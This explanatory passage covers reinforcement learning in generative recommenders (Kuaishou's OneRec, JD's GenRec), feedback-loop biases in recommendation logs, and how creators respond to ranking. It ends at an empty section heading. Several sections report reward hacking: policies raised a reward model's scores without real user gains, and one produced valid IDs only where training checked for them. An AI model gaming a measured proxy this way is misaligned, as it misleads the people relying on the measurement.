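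The ceiling isn't strict, because a company can train on only the better part of its log. In a later stage of training, Kuaishou drops the half of its sessions with the shortest play time. A company can also generate many candidates and use another model to choose among them. In one live test, users spent 1.11% more time in the app with a version of OneRec that had no reinforcement learning than with the old cascade.

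Reinforcement learning is meant to go further. The policy generates recommendations for Ana, which may include videos the old system never showed her. A reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. OneRec's policy therefore learns from its own recommendations, most of which no user sees, whereas YouTube's REINFORCE policy had to learn from those made by other systems. The gap in the log remains, because the reward model also learned from logged behaviour. If few people like Ana were shown pottery, the model's score for a pottery video is partly a guess.

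### The preference score

Kuaishou's main reward is the *preference score*, or P-Score. The network behind it has a separate branch for each kind of reaction, such as taps, long views and likes. A final layer combines what the branches have learned with information about the user and the video, and outputs one number, *p*. Its loss compares that number with every label at once:

loss = −Σₐ *w*ₐ [*y*ₐ log *p* + (1 − *y*ₐ) log(1 − *p*)]

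This is the cross-entropy of an ordinary ranker, except that all the actions share a single *p*. Kuaishou's engineers set the weights *w*ₐ. They present the score as a replacement for hand-tuned weighted sums, which treat all users alike. But setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

*p* = Σₐ *w*ₐ P(*a*) / Σₐ *w*ₐ

If a tap (weight 1) has a probability of 40%, a long view (weight 2) 30% and a like (weight 1) 4%, the ideal score is (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.26. This is a weighted average with the same weights for everyone, much like the formula X uses. A real network won't reach the ideal exactly, so its score may behave differently, but people still decide how much weight a like gets.

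### Scoring candidates against each other

OneRec generates 512 candidates for each of a random 1% of users and scores them all. The training method is a variant of *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which comes from work on language models. It converts each reward *r*ᵢ into an *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four candidates with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training lowers the probability of the first two IDs and raises that of the last two. The group's mean serves as the baseline, as in REINFORCE, so this method doesn't need a trained critic.

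Advantages depend only on how the rewards within a group compare. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 give the same four advantages, so training raises the probability of two poor videos because the other two are worse. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 also give the same advantages, although the differences may be nothing but error in the reward model. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a real problem when the policy already does well for a user, because all its candidates then score about the same.

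Both the number of candidates and the method of producing them affect the results. When Kuaishou enlarged the group from 128 candidates to 512, the gain in app time over the old cascade rose from 1.49% to 1.82%, but a group of 2,048 did no better. Producing the training candidates by beam search instead of random sampling raised the gain from 1.16% to 1.76%.

### Clipping and negative examples

The server that generates OneRec's training candidates receives new parameters only every 1,000 training steps, so the policy has usually changed since it produced them. Each update therefore uses the ratio ρ between a candidate's current probability and its old one, as in importance weighting. GRPO limits the update by maximising

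min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where clip(…) keeps ρ within the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the push on a good candidate stops once its probability has risen by 20%, and the push on a bad one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Clipping does not limit the penalty for a bad candidate that has become more probable since the server generated it. If its probability has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, ρ is 5 and the minimum selects the unclipped term, so an advantage of −1.34 counts as −6.7. A few such candidates can dominate an update. Kuaishou's variant caps the ratio for negative examples slightly above 1 + ε. With a cap of 1.3, the same candidate counts as −1.74.

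Negative examples can destabilise training even when the ratio is 1. OneRec-V2 also trains on videos that the old pipeline showed, and Kuaishou sets their ratio to 1 because they have no generation probability. For a token with probability π, the gradient on its score then has size |*A*|(1 − π). This works well for a good token, since the gradient shrinks as π approaches 1, but for a bad token the gradient is largest when π is near 0 and the model already almost never generates it.

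*Gradient-bounded policy optimization*, or GBPO, fixes this by changing what the current probability is divided by. For a negative example, it divides by the old probability or by 1 − π, whichever is larger. The push can then never exceed |*A*|π, the same limit as in ordinary click prediction. For an advantage of −1 and an unchanged policy, the sizes are:

| Probability of the bad token | Push at a ratio of 1 | Push with GBPO |
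|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Kuaishou, tested GBPO against five rival methods on Amazon reviews. With one of their two types of model, accuracy dropped sharply during GRPO training on all three datasets, while GBPO stayed stable. A rival that puts a fixed cap on negative updates reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than GBPO on every dataset, but its accuracy then dropped sharply too.

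As a side effect, suppressing bad candidates also pushes the probabilities of less likely tokens, including valid ones, down towards those of tokens that lead to no real video. This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, and most of what a bad token loses goes to the token that is already most likely. Most possible IDs match no video, since three tokens allow about 550 billion IDs for a few billion videos. After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the IDs that OneRec generated belonged to a real video.

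Kuaishou fixed this with a *format reward*. Training picks five of every 128 generated IDs at random, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the rest. This raised the share of valid IDs to 95% and increased app time by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%. An earlier version checked the five most probable IDs instead. Those five soon became 100% valid, but validity among all 128 rose for a while and then fell, so the policy had learned to produce valid IDs only where training checked for them.

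### What each reward did

Kuaishou first studied the method itself with a single reward, the *view-through rate*, the predicted probability that the user properly views the video. All live results below are changes relative to the old cascade.

| Candidates generated | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | App time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
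| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

At 128 candidates, people watched for longer but viewed about 15% fewer videos. The version without reinforcement learning had already lost 12.75% of views, and its loss grows with the number of candidates, so whatever picks the final videos from the list is a likelier cause than reinforcement learning. *OneRec Technical Report* warns that a gain in viewing time under this reward doesn't necessarily mean good recommendations.

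The table also shows that reinforcement learning adds less to app time as the number of candidates grows, from 0.49 percentage points at 32 candidates to 0.38 at 128 and 0.09 at 512. Kuaishou uses 512 candidates in production, where the gain is just below the 0.1% it counts as statistically significant. Reinforcement learning improved the first few candidates, which saves computation, but generating a long list and choosing well from it increased app time by nearly as much.

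*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. Kuaishou compared training on candidates from the current policy with training on candidates from the original imitation model. Using the current policy raised the predicted view-through rate by 5.6% but app time by only 0.04%. Kuaishou's report attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking". Watch time rose by 0.79%, so the higher reward did come with some longer viewing.

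The preference score gave a more balanced result. It raised app time by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in the Lite version, compared with OneRec without this reward. Watch time rose by 0.21% and 0.71%, and videos viewed rose by 0.17% and 0.35%.

A third kind of reward serves the platform's own policy. Without filtering, OneRec showed more clips from accounts that repackage viral videos than the old system had. Kuaishou capped these clips' share and, whenever they exceeded the cap, multiplied their preference scores by a number below 1. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app time held steady. Traditional systems can exercise similar control. X, for example, reduces the scores of whole classes of posts with simple multipliers, so the report goes too far in calling this kind of control fundamentally unavailable in such systems. OneRec's new feature is that the model learns to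 recommend fewer repackaged clips, so no later rule has to demote them.

The complete OneRec system was tested against the old cascade for a week on 5% of traffic. Its overall gain of 0.54% in the main app came from a version in which a reward model picked the final videos from the generated candidates. When users were shown the generator's own top choices, app time rose by 0.01%, likes fell by 2.00% and follows fell by 2.88%. Matching a mature pipeline at a tenth of the cost is still an achievement. But Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that the best version of OneRec again uses the generator as a retrieval stage, with another model ranking its output.

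### User feedback instead of a reward model

By the time of OneRec-V2, the system served a quarter of Kuaishou's requests, so the new version could take its reward from many real reactions to the system's own recommendations. The reward used the formula described earlier, which combines play-time percentiles with dislikes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares three ways of training the new model. The figures are for the main app and show changes from the first OneRec.

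| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Follows | +7.27% | +2.01% | +8.46% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |

The first OneRec also learned from a reward model, so the gains in the first column come mainly from the new network design. Switching to user feedback added 0.03 points of app time, well below Kuaishou's threshold, and lost most of the increase in likes, follows and comments. The preference score includes interactions and the feedback reward is mostly play time, so each reward raised the kind of activity it measures.

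The smaller differences deserve little weight, because comments rose by 6.39% instead of 0.94% in an earlier test in the same report that used the same feedback setting and baseline.

Rewards from user feedback remove one cause of reward hacking, although the report argues that they avoid it. A reward model can give a high score to a video that Ana would skip, and training will then steer the policy towards such mistakes. That can't happen when the reward depends on whether she actually skipped it. But play time is only a proxy for satisfaction, and a policy can increase it without pleasing anyone. For example, a video that plays while Ana sleeps still earns the full reward.

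Kuaishou's figures suggest that the results of training on real user feedback depend on which videos the feedback is about. When OneRec-V2 learned only from feedback on the old pipeline's recommendations, watch time rose by 1.05% over the first OneRec, but videos viewed fell by 0.90%, shares by 2.16% and comments by 4.98%. Adding feedback on OneRec's own recommendations turned all three declines into gains and cut the rise in watch time to 0.65%.

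A larger problem appeared when OneRec-V2 handled every request from a test group instead of a quarter of them. Views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite, compared with the first OneRec, even though semantic IDs were supposed to help new videos. The report calls the drop a critical challenge but doesn't explain it.

### Tests at JD

JD, a Chinese online shop, has reported two sets of results that don't depend on Kuaishou. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model for the feed on JD's home page. In a month-long test, with supervised training alone, the model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over the existing pipeline. With reinforcement learning added, the gains were 9.5% and 8.7%, so supervised training alone produced about nine-tenths of the improvement in clicks.

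The team had to guard against reward hacking because the policy found valid IDs that the reward model scored highly, even though the products had little to do with the shopper. A "relevance gate" sets the reward to zero for any product below a minimum relevance. Without the gate, the reward for the top candidate was 3.9% higher than after supervised training, but the share of cases in which the top 50 contained the product the shopper chose fell from 71.9% to 70.2%. With the gate, the reward rose by 18.0% and the share rose to 74.4%. Products that the shopper clicked or bought also receive the highest reward in their group, regardless of the reward model's score.

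The other JD study is the clearest case of a higher predicted reward with no detectable effect on user behavior. Xu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with GenRec's, trained a policy on a fixed mixture of GRPO and supervised learning. Offline, the predicted click reward of the policy's top ten candidates rose by 21%. In a two-week live test, product page views rose by 0.09% and time spent by 0.01%, while the click rate fell by 0.09%. None of these changes was statistically significant.

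They traced the problem to the reward model, a production ranker trained on JD's logs. On average it ranked products only about as well as the policy did, so it couldn't improve the policy much. Out of 50 candidates, the policy placed the product that a shopper chose next at position 15.8 on average, and the reward model placed it at 15.3. With 128 candidates, the reward model did slightly worse than the policy.

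But when the policy had ranked the right product outside its top third, the reward model moved it from position 30.1 to 18.7. Part of that gain comes from selecting cases the policy ranked badly, since even a random order would have put the product at about 25, but the rest reflects real information from the reward model. Xu and colleagues therefore apply GRPO only where the policy is unsure and the reward model clearly separates the right product from products generated for other shoppers. Only about 12% of examples pass both checks in their analysis. In an eight-day test, the new version raised page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both statistically significant. This test ran in different weeks and against a different control from the earlier live test, so the two results can't be compared directly.

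When the JD team trained standard GRPO on more data, accuracy dropped sharply as the policy exploited errors in the reward model. They went back to a single week of logs and say they have no robust remedy yet.

### Better at the top, worse further down

Most companies in this field use a generative model to supply hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. Chen, Yang and colleagues used five public datasets to test how GRPO affects such a long list. On one dataset, reviews of office products, the score for the top ten rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of cases where the top 500 contained the right product fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The same pattern appeared on all five datasets, though the loss was under one percentage point on three.

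The damage occurs because the log records only one next purchase per shopper, and in this set-up a candidate earns a positive reward only if it matches that purchase. For example, black ink is a sensible suggestion for nearly everyone who has just bought a printer, so the policy generates it often. But many of these shoppers buy something else next, and each time that happens, ink gets a negative advantage. Its probability then falls for everyone, including the shoppers who do buy ink next. When the researchers removed the negative advantages, both the damage and the gain at the top disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, the damage at least tripled.

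To fix this, they add a loss term that preserves the supervised model's ordering of products outside the sampled group. On the office data, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 lost points and kept the improvement in the top ten.

OneRec's preference score is graded, so a sensible video that Ana didn't watch can still get a positive advantage, and the damage may be smaller there. But the benefit in Kuaishou's tests shrank as the number of candidates rose from 32 to 512, which fits the same pattern. One Taobao system that passes 1,500 candidates to its ranker gained so little from reinforcement learning that the team didn't deploy it. GenRec is a counterexample, at least up to the top 50. Its training also rewards every product that the shopper clicked or bought on the page, whereas the public datasets have only one right answer.

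### Generative systems without reinforcement learning

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube adapts a pre-trained language model to semantic IDs and uses the resulting generative model in production to retrieve both long and short videos. The published training method does not use reinforcement learning. The model learns to predict clicked videos, and clicks are sampled for training in proportion to a hand-designed reward, so a click with ten times the reward of another appears ten times as often.

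That lets the model improve on pure imitation, but the logged behaviour still limits it. The model's probabilities become proportional to reward times logged frequency, as they did with uncorrected training in the ten-item example. In return, YouTube avoids most of the problems described above. There are no negative examples to destabilise training and no reward model for the policy to exploit, and fewer than 5% of the generated IDs are invalid.

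Meta's documented use of semantic IDs is more modest. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, reports that Meta, like Google and Kuaishou, feeds them into ordinary ranking models as input features. These models don't generate recommendations, but the IDs improve their predictions for new items. Chen, Yang and colleagues' list of generative recommenders trained with reinforcement learning or similar preference methods includes systems from Kuaishou, Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest, but none from YouTube or Meta.

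Alibaba's wholesale site 1688 uses *distillation*, in which the policy generates IDs and a teacher model supplies a full set of probabilities for each token. This gives more guidance than a single reward per video, but it can make popular products increasingly dominant. The teacher gives them higher probabilities, so the policy generates them more often and other products hardly appear in training. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one teacher for popular products and another for the rest, and always includes the correct IDs of less popular products in training. In a 15-day test, sales value was 3.4% higher than with the site's existing generative recommender.

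Kuaishou has also tried applying the reward while the model generates. Reinforcement learning builds a company's preferences into the model's parameters, so every change of goal means more training. Yang and colleagues leave the generator alone and rank each possible next token by

log P(token) + *R*(token) / β

where *R* estimates the value of the videos that the token leads to, and β sets how closely the result stays to the original model. Say one token has a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. At β = 1 the first token ranks higher, and at β = 0.4 the second does. Because the reward acts at every token, beam search is less likely to discard a valuable video early for having an improbable first token. Kuaishou has deployed the method, and its engineers can change β or the reward without retraining the generator.

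## How a recommender distorts its own training data

A recommender's log gives the next model a distorted picture of users' tastes, even if those tastes never change. The log records only what people did with the items that earlier models chose, in the positions those models gave them. The distortions have several causes, which researchers often confuse. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) collected more than 180 papers and found that many used the same term for different biases.

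*Exposure bias* arises because the log has no outcome for an item the user never saw. If the app has never shown Ana a pottery video and the model counts that as a "no", the app will continue to show her none. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that she watches it. They fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of two million users.

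*Position bias* comes from the layout of the page. People tap items near the top more often, whatever their quality, so the logged taps overstate the quality of the items that the previous model ranked highest.

*Popularity bias* occurs in the recommendations themselves, when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity justifies. A widely loved clip should get many impressions, so only the excess counts as bias.

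Even a sensible model can have popularity bias. Suppose it guards against small samples by adding 90 imaginary showings to each video's record, at the catalogue's average tap rate of 5%. A pottery video with 2 taps from 10 showings to people like Ana then gets an estimated rate of (4.5 + 2) / 100 = 6.5%. A hit with 1,000 taps from 10,000 showings gets an estimate of about 10%, so it ranks first, even if the pottery video's true rate is 20%. The adjustment is reasonable, since most videos with 2 taps from 10 showings were just lucky. But across the catalogue, it shifts showings from little-known videos to hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) explains popularity bias at Netflix in much the same way.

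### Position bias in numbers

The usual model of position bias, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) sets out, multiplies two probabilities:

P(tap) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(the item appeals to her)

Suppose users look at the top slot 90% of the time and at a lower slot 30% of the time. Video A, in the top slot, gets taps on 9% of impressions. Video B, in the lower slot, gets taps on 6%. Dividing each video's tap rate by the chance of a look gives an appeal of 0.09 / 0.9 = 10% for A and 0.06 / 0.3 = 20% for B. So B is twice as appealing, although its tap rate is lower.

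| | A in the top slot | B in the top slot |
|---|---|---|
| Tap rate of A | 9% | 3% |
| Tap rate of B | 6% | 18% |
| Taps per 100 pages | 15 | 21 |

A ranker that sorts by raw tap rate will leave A on top, and next month's log will again show 9% and 6%. If B had started on top, the same ranker would have left B there. Each order produces data that supports it, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. B can move up only if it is more than three times as appealing as A, because the top slot gets three times as many looks. With an appeal of 35%, for example, B would get taps on 10.5% of impressions, enough to pass A's 9%.

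The formula assumes that position affects only whether people look. But Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that people also trust a system's top results and may overrate them. If that trust raises A's appeal in the top slot from 10% to 12%, the log shows a tap rate of 10.8%, and the correction returns 12% instead of 10%.

### When retraining corrects the log

The feedback loop sometimes repairs its own data. In the ten-item example that Chen and colleagues used at YouTube, item *j* earns a reward of *j*, and the old policy favours the worst items. One round of training without importance weights raised the expected reward from 4.0 to 5.5. Suppose the new policy now goes live and fills a new log, and engineers train on that log in the same naive way. Each round multiplies an item's share by its reward and rescales the total to 100%, so after *n* rounds

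share of item *j* ∝ (11 − *j*) × *j*ⁿ

| Rounds of naive training | Expected reward | Share of the best item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 46% |

Better items get more reward, so they take up more of the next log, and the old policy's bad choices gradually stop mattering. Mixing old logs back into the training data would slow this down. But if the old policy had never shown item 10, that item's share would stay at zero, and training would settle on item 9. A real log can also lose good items by chance, since a video shown only a few times may get no taps.

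Retraining also can't correct for early luck between equally good items. Suppose a bread clip and a pasta clip are equally appealing and start with one tap each, and the app shows them in proportion to their taps. If the pasta clip gets the next tap, it has two of the three taps and gets two-thirds of the impressions. Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

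The split eventually settles, and if each clip starts with one tap, every final split is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one clip ends up with at least three-quarters of the taps, and a 20% chance that one gets at least nine-tenths. Anyone reading the log would conclude that users clearly preferred that clip. If the clips instead start with 100 taps each, each clip's final share falls between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases.

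A slightly better clip eventually wins, but very slowly. With tap rates of 10% and 9%, the app needs about 1,000 times as many taps to halve the ratio of the weaker clip's tap total to the stronger one's.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated the loop with 100 users whose tastes never change in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Each user has a fixed value for every item. In each round, users pick one new item based on what they know of its value and how high it ranks in their recommendations. The system shows random new items for ten rounds, then retrains after every round for 90 more. Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders, including a popularity list and matrix factorisation, with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knows everyone's tastes.

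*Homogenisation* is the extent to which users behave more alike than their tastes warrant. To measure it, the study paired each user with the user most similar to them according to the recommender. It calculated the overlap between their histories by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. If Ana and another user each picked ten items, and five were the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The study then subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

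When the recommenders trained only once, homogenisation rose slightly and then disappeared. With repeated training, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, with no matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value also tended to be more homogenised. However, the simulated users already knew, on average, about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so large gains in value were unlikely.

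The result also depends on how the researchers pair users. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), they at first paired users by their true tastes, which changed one line among hundreds in the code. With this pairing, matrix factorisation and a recommender based on item attributes made users *less* alike than the ideal system did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable. People with the same tastes should watch many of the same things, and an ideal system helps them do so. Chaney and colleagues instead paired users whom the recommender treated as similar, perhaps wrongly, and tested whether they started to behave alike. Their finding therefore supports a narrower claim than "recommenders make everyone the same".

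Even the direction of the effect varies across other simulations. In one setting of *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from its own recommendations made users less alike than one that learned from uniformly random data did.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a loop in which the user's tastes are assumed to change. A system shows one simulated user five of 100 items at a time. Clicking an item changes her interest in it by a small fixed amount, upward for some items and downward for others. If she is shown an item and doesn't click it, her interest changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues call the system *degenerate* if her interests drift without limit from where they began.

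They tested five ways of choosing items over 5,000 steps, and her interests drifted under all of them. The drift was fastest under a system that always picked the items in which her interest could grow fastest. Next came a system given her exact current interests, followed by Thompson sampling, an upper-confidence rule and random choice. All except random choice soon narrowed her recommendations to about five items. Adding a little noise to the second system sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find items that her clicks reinforced more strongly. The best remedies were constant exploration and a steady supply of new items.

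Only part of this result depends on changing tastes. If her interests were fixed, a system that knew them exactly would still show her the same five items forever, because the ranking of items would never change. Her narrow feed would then show how the system selects items, not that her interests were narrow. The drift towards extreme interests, however, follows directly from the rule that each click or non-click changes her interests.

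*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest simulation, which starts from the real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. It simulates two years of choices with monthly retraining. It tests eight recommenders and varies how often users follow them, from never to always.

On Amazon, heavier use of recommendations usually concentrated demand on fewer items. As users went from never following the most extreme recommender to always following it, inequality between items rose from 0.71 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and one simple method slightly reduced it. A recommender that makes shoppers more alike may therefore have little effect on music listeners, who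 had more than six times as many items to choose from in this dataset.

Barlacchi and colleagues also stress that each individual's consumption became less diverse over the two years, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But the decline occurred at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero, where recommendations can't have narrowed users' choices. The likelier cause is the rule for users' own choices, which draws 40% of the options from what a user has already bought or played and 40% from the most popular items.

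### What happened on Spotify and Netflix

Live experiments show less uniformity than the simulations suggest. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports a test in which Spotify gave some users podcast suggestions based on their music listening and gave others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. The test covered about 900,000 premium users in seventeen countries, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). Personalisation reduced the diversity of the average user's podcast listening by 11.51% but raised the diversity of listening across all users by 5.96%, as different people's listening became less alike.

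The comparison with popularity lists helps explain this, since those lists show the same podcasts to everyone in a group. That explanation also fits Chaney and colleagues' finding that, when users were paired at random, the popularity list made the paired users more alike than any other recommender did. Personalised systems can still concentrate demand. The survey describes a sales study in which two algorithms led customers to buy the same products.

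In a much larger test at Netflix, Aridor and colleagues compared two versions of its recommender on 8.56 million subscribers from February to April 2025. One version stayed frozen, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the 60-day test. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share of plays and adds up the results. The index is 0.5 if two titles each get half the plays, and 0.25 if four titles each get a quarter.

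The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the bottom half of the catalogue barely changed. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, so the less popular titles were worth recommending. None of the improvements targeted titles by popularity, which supports the explanation that popularity bias comes from sparse data. Better models can match a title to its audience with less data, but the least popular titles still have too little for them to do so.

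This is good evidence that popularity bias can shrink as recommenders improve. All the researchers worked at Netflix, but a model by Zielnicki and colleagues gives some support to the direction of the result. It implies that returning to matrix factorisation would make viewing less diverse. It is less clear how far the finding extends to short videos. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, while Ana's app has 20 million videos, most with very little data.

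Neither live test isolates the feedback loop, because both compare one recommender with another. If a loop narrows both versions' recommendations equally, comparing them won't reveal it. A/B tests in which both versions train on the same log also have what *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls *symbiosis bias*. The paper finds evidence of this bias in a field experiment on a recommender with millions of users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that fully isolating the two groups is often infeasible. One of YouTube's exploration tests came closer because it trained its two models on separate data.

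### What better data costs

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to show some items at random. *KuaiRand* describes how Kuaishou did this over about two weeks in spring 2022. Its engineers chose 7,583 videos, after removing advertisements and other spam. Each time the system produced a list of recommendations for a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one video with a random one from this pool, without the user's knowledge. Kuaishou keeps the exact chance secret, but the published data contain 1,186,059 random showings.

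Earlier datasets of this kind were much smaller or lacked important information. One from Yahoo has 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen items, and another, called Coat, has 4,640. The Open Bandit dataset has about 2.7 million random showings but only 80 items, and it doesn't identify users, so researchers can't follow anyone over time.

Random showings let researchers test a model on items that no recommender selected for the user, but they don't remove every bias. Kuaishou started with more than 200,000 users and kept the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos. Every list had the same chance of including a random video, so the users who remained were mostly heavy users. Each video also had only about 156 random showings on average. At a tap rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a good video from a slightly better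 one.

Random recommendations are also unpopular with users. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that a fully random Netflix home page would reduce engagement by 16%, compared with 12% for a popularity list and 4% for matrix factorisation. If the loss is proportional, making 1% of pages random would reduce engagement by about 0.16%. Two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which people watched something by only 0.21%, so collecting even a small amount of random data can cancel out most of two months' progress on a mature platform.

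Correcting for position bias needs less randomness. To learn how often people look at each slot, engineers can randomly swap the first item with, say, the fourth. Over many swaps, both slots hold equally appealing items, so a tap rate of 12% in the first slot and 4% in the fourth means people look at the fourth a third as often. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) gets similar information without new swaps by using cases where different rankers had already placed the same result at different positions.

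Engineers can then weight each tap by the inverse of the chance of a look, as they do with survey answers. This weighting adds noise. In a slot that people look at 3% of the time, each tap counts about 33 times, so one accidental tap can outweigh dozens of deliberate ones near the top. Engineers can also give the ranker the position as an input during training, then score every candidate as if it were in the same slot. Without swapping some items' positions, however, training may not separate the taps that top items get because of their position from those they get because the last model ranked them correctly.

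A platform can reserve some traffic for new items, as X does for authors with small audiences. This gives each item a fairer start, like the 100 taps in the urn example. But showing each of YouTube's 20 million new videos a day 100 times would take 2 billion impressions a day, and at a tap rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate would still be 3 percentage points.

Producers can also tailor their videos to the trials. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that a trial measures a video's cover and first three seconds but not its substance. In the paper's toy model, the platform has a fixed number of trial views, and producers add mass-produced videos designed to barely pass the trial. When these videos triple the amount of new content, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but Kuaishou had a similar problem with repackaged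 viral videos.

### How creators respond to ranking

When creators make more of what ranking rewards, they change the catalogue as well as the log. In 2018, the year Facebook turned to "meaningful social interactions", BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) opens with his warning. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues more generally that people learn from ranking what spreads, so ranking can change the supply of posts even when it changes no reader's mind. The mechanism is plausible, but his article is a commentary and doesn't measure it.

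Theory suggests that creators' responses can undermine sensible designs. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* treats creators as players who each choose content to maximise their exposure. In this model, creators make broadly appealing content when the recommender explores a lot and specialise when it explores little. One reason may be that spreading impressions widely reduces a niche creator's reward for matching a small audience exactly. Exploration could therefore reduce the number of niche videos people make, even though it helps a recommender discover those that already exist.

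*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds a similar problem with ranking purely by relevance to the viewer. In one example, such ranking gives creators no reason to put in effort, and quality collapses. A platform can do better by rewarding creators with attention, including attention from people outside their natural audience.

Some evidence suggests that creators try to adapt. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which creators who thought that algorithms favoured provocative content changed what they made, and some suspected that toxic comments helped their posts spread. These beliefs about ranking may be wrong.

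In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how creators on Facebook respond to more likes and comments. They chose 2% of professional creators at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with a similar group, these creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but they posted only 0.19% more. At that rate, a creator whose likes doubled would post less than 1% more.

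Some creators responded more than others. The researchers split them into two groups by the feature that best predicted a response. Posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1 points) in one group and by a statistically insignificant 0.11% in the other. Creators in YouTube's exploration test also responded.

The Facebook experiment measured only how much creators posted, so the small average effect doesn't show that they ignore ranking. It also boosted all of a creator's posts alike, which gave creators no new reason to prefer an angry post to a thoughtful one. Peretti complained about a change that favoured some kinds of post over others, and this experiment can't show how strongly creators respond to that kind of change.

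Facebook went on to use the differences between creators in its ranking, giving more weight to those likely to respond with more good posts. Suppose Ana would get a value of 1.0 from a post whose author will never post again, and 0.6 from one whose author will post again only if someone reacts. If the second author's next post is also worth 0.6 to her and later value is counted at 80%, showing the second post is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The second post is the better choice even though Ana likes it less today, and its author's other followers also get the next post. LinkedIn has worked on the same idea. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes ranking the feed partly by how much a reader's reaction would encourage the creator to make more.

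## Whether recommenders change what users want

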